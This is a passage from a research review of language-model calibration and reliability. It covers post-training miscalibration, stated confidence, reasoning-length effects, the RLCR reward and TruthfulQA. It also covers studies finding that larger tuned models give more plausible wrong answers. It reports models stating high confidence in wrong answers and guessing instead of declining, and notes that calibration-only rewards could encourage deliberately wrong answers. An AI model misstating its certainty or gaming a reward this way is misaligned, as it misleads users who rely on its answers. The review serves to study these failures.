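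The study included more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA, the word problems of GSM8K, and a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration showed no trend with capability, unlike in the multiple-choice studies. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

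To separate the effects of each training stage, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: one with only pretraining, one with instruction tuning as well, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives, since pretraining and instruction tuning both minimise cross-entropy, which favours calibration, and DPO does not.

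LLaMA-7B lost calibration during instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B mainly during preference training. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues measured calibration from the probabilities of single tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between whole answers. The studies also used different instruction data, and Zhu and colleagues tested RLHF rather than DPO. Cross-entropy training protects calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and only if the model doesn't overfit, so a small or artificial instruction set could harm calibration when a better one wouldn't. Each result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model family, so together they aren't enough to establish which stage raised GPT-4's ECE.

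Nakkiran and colleagues also found that chain of thought breaks calibration on mathematics problems, even in pretrained models, as their theory predicts. To adjust its confidence in an answer, a model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. It can do this for the capital of France, but for a long calculation it usually has to do the calculation first.

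They tested this by training small add-ons for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from the question. The add-ons predicted these distributions poorly when the model used chain of thought, which was also when the model was poorly calibrated.

Pretrained models that used chain of thought were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the measured confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics set.

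### Asking the model how sure it is

Post-training can leave a model's token probabilities worse calibrated than the confidence it states in its answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Meta's Llama-2-70B. They also tested five post-trained assistants on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

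Many of these assistants didn't reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten sampled answers to each question instead. To measure stated confidence, one of their prompts asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and they took the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE for both methods. They define ECE using squared gaps, so these figures aren't comparable with those from other papers.

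| Model | TriviaQA, samples | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, samples | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, samples | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

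Stated confidence had a lower ECE than confidence estimated from samples in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Much of the gain came from making the model consider alternatives. When the prompt asked for only one guess, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.201, only slightly better than the 0.219 from samples, and Claude 1's was 0.265, worse than the ECE from its samples.

The advantage is smaller by the Brier score, which Tian and colleagues computed after applying temperature scaling to both kinds of confidence. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.077 with samples and 0.081 with stated confidence from four guesses, while Claude 1 scored 0.117 and 0.176. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence improved GPT-4's score from 0.362 to 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence.

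The comparison may also make confidence estimated from the Claude models' samples look slightly worse calibrated than it is. Tian and colleagues used the default settings, which for Claude excluded less likely tokens, so the samples probably agreed more often than the model's full probabilities would imply. The comparison is also between two measures of the same post-trained model, so it doesn't show that stated confidence is as well calibrated as the pretrained model's probabilities were.

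### Repairs and their limits

A single temperature often corrects only part of a model's miscalibration. When Tian and colleagues fitted one to GPT-4's sampled confidence, ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA. Xie, Chen and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) that only a few tokens in an ordinary response carry its facts. A temperature fitted to all the tokens can therefore leave the model overconfident about the factual ones.

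Their alternative adds a layer that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. They train this layer on general instructions and responses. When the original model's most likely token is wrong, the training pushes the probabilities closer to equal. Changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. The table shows the ECE for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

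| Test | No repair | One temperature | A temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

These are large improvements, but they don't always carry over to other models. For Qwen-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. A lower ECE also doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. On TruthfulQA, the repaired Llama model was right 32% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.264. It would have had a better score, 0.218, by giving every answer a confidence of 32%.

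*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes another remedy, an extra round of fine-tuning after RLHF or DPO that is intended to restore calibration without losing the benefits of preference training. The researchers tested it on four open models chosen for their notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was already decent. Studies of such remedies may therefore make the typical loss of calibration look larger than it is.

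Two papers from January 2026, *BaseCal* and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, use the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. This lets the post-trained model keep writing the answers while the better-calibrated pretrained model helps estimate how likely they are to be correct. But this works only where the pretrained model is well calibrated, and the results on chain of thought and on "none of the above" show that it often isn't. The pretrained model may also give a low probability to a correct answer that the post-trained model reached through long reasoning.

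Such repairs also require the pretrained model, which the developers of closed systems like GPT-4 generally don't release. Temperature scaling requires token probabilities or many repeated samples. Someone using a chat window usually has neither, and can only ask the assistant for a confidence estimate.

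## Stated confidence in later chat and reasoning models

OpenAI could compare GPT-4 before and after post-training because it had both versions and the probabilities they assigned to each answer option. Outsiders usually have neither for later frontier models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best closed reasoning models generally don't reveal token probabilities. Researchers therefore study whether post-training still harms calibration by using repeated sampling, models' stated confidence, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

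The closest match to OpenAI's test is *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It compared pretrained and post-trained open-weight models from four families on MMLU, again using the probabilities of the lettered options. The post-trained versions were consistently overconfident. Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct had an average ECE of 0.237 across MMLU's 57 subjects.

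That is about three times the 0.074 that OpenAI reported for post-trained GPT-4, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI probably averaged the error over all four answer options, which would roughly halve it. Luo and colleagues averaged over separate subjects, and small sets of questions produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. Still, these results don't suggest that the penalty had disappeared by 2025.

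Luo and colleagues also found an ECE of 0.212 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions. They reduced the calibration error of both GPT-4o and Gemma without using the correct answers, by choosing the temperature that best matched each post-trained model's probabilities to those of a pretrained model. GPT-4o's pretrained version isn't public, so they used Gemma's instead. They used only questions on which the post-trained and pretrained models chose the same option, because otherwise the pretrained model's confidence refers to a different answer. ECE fell to 0.086 for Gemma and 0.070 for GPT-4o. Outsiders can therefore sometimes improve a closed model's calibration, as long as its developer reveals token probabilities.

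### Two calibration tests on SimpleQA

In November 2024, Wei and colleagues published two calibration tests on SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI had selected to be hard for its own models. In the first test, they asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, then compared the percentages with accuracy. Models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was well below the confidence they stated. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini.

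The second test measured confidence by agreement among 100 repeated answers. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model, and the larger model in each pair was again better calibrated. Of all the models, o1-preview was the best calibrated, and its repeated answers contained information about its reliability that its stated percentages didn't. However, Wei and colleagues counted answers as the same only if the text matched, so different wordings of one answer would be counted separately. This would lower the measured confidence and could hide some overconfidence.

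*SimpleQA* (2024) published calibration plots without expected calibration error (ECE) values, so it's hard to measure later progress against them. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the stated-confidence test on Chinese questions and ranked the same two pairs of OpenAI models in the same order. It also tested Qwen2.5 models and found that calibration improved at each step from 3 billion to 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Every model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%.

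Two years later, overconfidence was still common. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which used SimpleQA's confidence prompt, reports that models from different families consistently stated high confidence in wrong answers. When a model wrote that it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the percentage added little information. The researchers collected the questions to study different kinds of hallucination, so confident mistakes may have been more common in their sample than in ordinary use.

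### How higher accuracy lowers calibration error

A model can become better calibrated without getting better at judging its own answers. If its confidence is too high at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is 80 points on a test where it gets 10% right and 5 points on one where it gets 85% right, but on both tests it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

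Mei and colleagues found that four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 usually stated a confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. The models looked well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, because they got most of those questions right. They were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

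For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tests was −1. A model whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty should have a correlation near that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.69 and was the best calibrated of the four overall.

The same problem affects comparisons between large and small models, because larger models are usually more accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore plotted calibration error against accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is the maximum possible overconfidence at that accuracy. Among the mostly overconfident combinations of model and answer style, they found little relationship between accuracy and calibration error apart from the effect of this limit, which is lower for more accurate models.

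Another solution is to compare two generations with about the same accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its successor Qwen3-32B, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with one clear answer each.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
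|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 71.1% | 0.207 | 51.1% | 0.403 |

The newer model was almost exactly as accurate as the older one but considerably more overconfident. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.769 to 0.650 on TriviaQA. On harder exam questions, the two models had similar Brier scores. This comparison covers only one generational change in one model family, but it shows that a newer model doesn't always state its confidence more accurately.

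### Does reasoning help?

Yoon and colleagues compared each of six open-weight reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with a similar model that doesn't reason at length. For each question, the model gave an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

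The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on, are identical to three decimal places on every test, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of them changes the count to 27 of 30, which is still a strong result. The table shows three of the other pairs.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
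| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these improvements, because accuracy barely rose in two of the comparisons, both on TriviaQA, and fell in the other four. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4, yet its ECE was lower. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, GLM-Z1's average stated confidence must have been about 11 points lower than GLM-4's.

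Yoon and colleagues then edited the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen to see which parts mattered for calibration. When they cut the passages where the model considered alternatives or went back over its work, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain of thought. When they cut the passage where the model assessed its own confidence, ECE rose only to 0.063. So most of the benefit seems to come from thinking further about the question. But removing the rival answers also makes the remaining one look better supported, which could by itself raise the model's confidence.

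Non-reasoning models improved too when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of this kind of reasoning in the prompt. In this version of the test, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning.

### Why longer reasoning can increase overconfidence

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and reached a less favourable conclusion. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence also rose by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster.

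On SimpleQA, ECE went up with extra reasoning, while accuracy hardly improved because a model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned. Mei and colleagues separately analyzed the questions that the models got wrong at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence in a wrong answer. That average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort.

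Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence, though by a different measure. They took statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, removed the confidence label scientists had attached to each, and asked models to predict it. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second set, which covered how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

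This test measures a model's knowledge of other people's confidence. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask how sure the model was of each label, so a model could fail the test and still be well calibrated about its own predictions. As the reasoning budget increased, accuracy first rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, but the published reports print the labels beside the statements, so the model could have found the answers by searching.

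These studies conflict mostly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared long reasoning with ordinary short reasoning, whereas the other two groups had the same reasoning model reason for longer. Considering some alternatives can lower a model's unjustified confidence, but with further reasoning it may only produce more arguments for an answer it has already chosen. This would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration didn't reliably improve when they forced reasoning models to continue by adding the word "Wait" to a finished chain.

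The choice of models may also matter. Yoon and colleagues tested medium-sized open-weight models. Mei and colleagues tested closed models without a non-reasoning version for comparison, so their results can't show whether o3-mini is better or worse calibrated than a similar model that doesn't reason.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. This need not contradict Mei and colleagues, because models usually need less reasoning for easy questions, where higher confidence is justified. Raising the reasoning effort on a fixed set of questions is a better test of what extra reasoning does.

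Zeng and colleagues also found that the benefits of reasoning training depended on the task. Training on examples of reasoning improved stated calibration on reasoning problems, and reinforcement learning improved it further. But on factual questions, reasoning models replied "I don't know" much less often.

Stated confidence may partly reflect a model's readiness to give an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for their confidence and then let them either commit to an answer or abstain. In models without long reasoning, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. It was generally a better predictor of whether the model committed to an answer.

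Reasoning models showed the same general pattern, but in four of seven tests their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. A long chain of thought often determines the answer before the model writes its final words, so the probabilities of those words reflect little of the earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence is therefore more useful in reasoning models, though it remains biased.

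### Training models to state honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state its confidence too, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

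$$R = o - (f - o)^2.$$

The table shows what a model earns from an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model earns the most by stating 70%. In general, if the chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

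$$q^2 - (f-q)^2.$$

The second term disappears when the model states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $q^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to give its best answer.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model that honestly stated 70% confidence in its answer would lose 0.21 points on average, but it would lose nothing by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage such deliberately wrong answers.

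The Brier penalty can never exceed one point, which prevents a deliberately wrong answer from scoring better than an honest one. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining has no upper limit and would allow this. If it were subtracted from the one-point reward for a correct answer, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score zero.

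Damani and colleagues tested the method on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the trained model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

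| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA after ordinary training is the accuracy effect again. The model was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't help identify mistakes. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

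RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It was less successful at identifying which answers were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.69, and its Brier score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by stating 62% confidence in every answer. Much of the improvement came from lowering its average confidence to match its accuracy.

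In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics. On mathematics tests, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, with nearly identical accuracy. On other subjects, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

The change in reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty did. Damani and colleagues gave the conventionally trained model RLCR's instructions to analyse its confidence, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, which also cut its token use by more than half.

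On tasks it wasn't trained on, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.21. When asked the same question repeatedly, it could also give several incompatible answers with high confidence, so that its stated confidences added up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier system that has already gone through other post-training.

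Accurate confidence percentages also don't stop a model from guessing. Under RLCR, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns $0.05^2$, or 0.0025 points, on average if the model states 5% confidence. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most zero, so the model still has a slight incentive to guess. A reader who ignores the percentage on such a guess will usually be misinformed.

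## Larger instruction-tuned models that answer instead of declining

A larger model usually knows more, but the number of falsehoods it states also depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although test scores usually rise with size.

Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people would get each question wrong because of a misconception. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. It also blamed the US government for the September 11 attacks.

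Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. They are false but common in the training text, so a model that predicts text well gives them a high probability. Larger models should therefore produce more imitative falsehoods but fewer mistakes of ignorance, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 × 123.

The researchers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" and irrelevant facts both passed. The table splits their published scores into three groups. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models similar to GPT-3.

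| Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 63.0% | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 68.1% | 12.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 76.4% | 4.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 79.6% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 56.4% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 73.2% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Human participant | 6% | 7% | 87% |

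From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the share of false answers rose by about 17 points. The share of informative true answers also rose, by 4 points, but the share of uninformative true answers fell by almost 21, which explains the largest model's lower truthfulness score.

A model can give an uninformative reply without admitting ignorance. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

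### How much of the decline was imitation?

Smaller models' empty answers probably don't entirely explain why larger models scored lower on truthfulness. In a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to prepared true and false answers, so a model couldn't score well by writing something empty. GPT-J was still 12% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo, although no model did significantly better than random guessing.

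Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions did not explain their errors on the original ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

The way the questions were selected counted against the largest GPT-3. For 437 of them, the researchers tested candidates on that model and discarded those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On those 380, the average truth score was 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3, 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and 0.284 for the largest. The unfiltered questions therefore still show the decline up to 6.7 billion parameters, but not the further drop at 175 billion.

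A prompt that encouraged truthful answers cut the largest GPT-3 model's false answers from 80% to 42%, mostly by making it commit to an answer less often. Uninformative answers rose from 2% to 37%, while informative true answers rose only from 18% to 21%.

Later models partly reversed the trend. Lin and colleagues added results for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences, Google DeepMind's Gopher, and an early Anthropic assistant. Truthfulness rose again among the largest models as size increased, though very slowly. Anthropic's model became less truthful as it got larger when its developers left out the training that built an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" into its parameters.

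TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing frontier models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models have probably seen them in training, and post-training can easily target famous misconceptions. An outside checker also disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers, so a difference of a few points between two high-scoring models is almost meaningless.

### Zhou and colleagues' 32 models

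The TruthfulQA questions were deliberately misleading, so they can't show whether larger models also replace empty replies with falsehoods on ordinary tasks. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Nature*, September 2024), tested this on ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve models from BLOOM, an open international research project. The GPT models ranged from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each family included both pretrained models and models with instruction tuning or other post-training.

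There were five types of task:

- adding two numbers
- solving anagrams
- answering geographical questions about which cities lie near a given place
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by putting a date into a different format

To find out whether models fail where people would expect them to, the researchers estimated how hard each question is for a person, using features such as the number of digits to carry in an addition, the number of letters in an anagram and the obscurity of a city. They also surveyed people about the difficulty of sample questions and used the responses to put all five tasks on a common scale.

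They asked each question in 15 wordings and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that didn't address the question.

Models got more questions wrong as the questions became harder for humans. But the larger, more heavily tuned models improved mostly on hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found no difficulty level, across the tasks, at which a user could assume the answer was right.

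The larger and more heavily tuned models avoided answering far less often. They gave more correct answers than the early models, but also many more plausible wrong ones. The following invented figures show how correct and wrong answers can both increase.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Avoidant | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Later | 45 | 50 | 5 | 53% |

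The later model gives 45 fewer avoidant responses, 15 more correct answers and 30 more incorrect ones. It is more accurate overall, but users have less reason to believe the answers it gives.

Zhou and colleagues measured models' tendency to answer beyond their knowledge with the same ratio as the Omniscience hallucination rate. In the invented example, this ratio rises from 29% to 91%. If TruthfulQA's uninformative true answers are counted as avoidant, the ratio rises from 73% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 97% for the largest.

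The wording of a question had less effect on the larger and more heavily tuned models. It still changed the results in some cases, including on some easy questions, so a user couldn't remove the problem by learning one good way to ask.

### Can people catch the errors?

Wrong answers matter more when users don't notice them. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark a model's responses to questions as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. According to the technology site Futurism, participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

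The most harmful mistake people can make when checking a model's answers is to accept a wrong one as correct. Zhou and colleagues found very few combinations of task and difficulty where people did this rarely enough for the model to be safe to use under human supervision. People often couldn't tell when an answer to a hard question was wrong. They checked answers to easy questions more reliably, but the models still made errors on those, and someone who trusts a model with easy work may not check it at all.

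In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert argues that users can't solve the problem by supervising models, because they rely on them too much and fail to recognise wrong results. Futurism reported that his co-author José Hernández-Orallo suggested a threshold above which a chatbot would reply that it doesn't know. This would help with the hardest questions, but a threshold based on difficulty for people would miss the errors the study found on easy questions. To catch those, the threshold would have to depend on the model's own chance of being right, which is a calibration problem.

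### Did size and tuning cause the change?

The paper's title names both size and instruction tuning as causes. The GPT results can't separate their effects, because OpenAI changed the size, the training data and the post-training methods between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The other families are more informative, since Meta released Llama 2 with and without chat training at the same sizes, and BLOOM has a tuned counterpart, BLOOMZ, at each size. But a difference between a pretrained model and its tuned version may only show that the tuned version has learned to respond to a prompt by answering it.

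This is also why the fall in avoidance is hard to interpret. In the Euronews article *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, Desmarais (2024) wrote that newer models are less likely to admit they can't answer a question. But many of the early models' avoidant responses weren't admissions that they couldn't answer. A pretrained model that responds to an anagram with more anagrams has continued the text in a reasonable way, and would do the same with an anagram it could solve. When tuning removes such responses, the model attempts questions it previously ignored and gets some wrong, but it hasn't necessarily lost an ability to recognise its limits.

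The change can still harm users, because a wrong word of the right length is easier to mistake for a solution than a string of anagrams is. The study gives good evidence that failures became harder to notice, but weaker evidence that models became worse at judging what they know.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models on several sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose with parameter count in both groups, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. Tuned models were not consistently more accurate, and on open-ended questions they were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions. These results suggest that size explains more of the increase in correct answers, while tuning mainly affects how the model responds.

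### What changed after 2023

The newest models in the *Nature* paper date from 2023. Zhou and colleagues published a follow-up document with dozens of examples from four later models: OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On very hard questions, the two o1 models often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

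These examples show that the failures still occurred, but not how often. The researchers took the examples of failure to decline from the hardest 1% of questions in each task, where any model that attempts an answer will usually be wrong. They also showed that models could get a question right in one wording and wrong in another. But three of the four models ran in their ordinary chat interfaces, where the same wording can produce different answers on different attempts. A single pair of responses therefore can't isolate the effect of the wording.

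Claude 3.5 Sonnet also behaved very differently on SimpleQA, where it declined far more often than GPT-4o. A model that often declines to name an obscure prizewinner may still attempt every anagram, perhaps because its post-training included many examples of declining when it didn't know a fact and few of declining when a puzzle was too hard. We can't judge how willing a model is to decline in general from its results on one type of task.

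Anthropic's earlier results for the Claude 3 family are a clearer exception to the trend. In its March 2024 model card, Anthropic sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and unsure. On a set of multi-part questions, accuracy rose from 43.8% for Claude 2.1 to 62.8% for Claude 3 Opus, and the share of incorrect answers fell by about half. On 100 obscure questions, Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5% correctly, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and again gave fewer incorrect answers.

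Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and it had chosen the 100 obscure questions because they tended to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 models. This favours any successor, much as TruthfulQA's filter worked against the largest GPT-3. Even so, a more capable model can give more correct answers without also giving more wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 gave more of both when it replaced o1 a year later.

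Some evidence also goes against the claim about easy questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised several popular benchmarks to remove badly written and mislabeled questions. Such questions had accounted for about 75% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple math word problems. On the revised benchmarks, more capable models generally made fewer errors, and the best got perfect scores on a few.

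Label errors can't explain much of what Zhou and colleagues found on additions and anagrams, because a program can check the answers. "Reliable" also has different meanings in the two papers. A model can make fewer mistakes overall, as the 2025 paper found, while the remaining ones occur on questions where a user wouldn't expect them.

### Telling missing knowledge from unwillingness to answer

A model's accuracy can be low because it doesn't know the facts or because it knows them and declines to state them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much models know. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, all about facts that a model has to remember because it can't work them out, such as the year a museum opened. After removing ambiguous questions, Li put the remaining 1,311 to 201 models from 27 developers.

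Among 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2$ = 0.91). Li attributes this to how facts are distributed across the web, where a few appear very often and a great many appear rarely. On this account, each model recalls facts down to some level of rarity, and larger models recall rarer ones.

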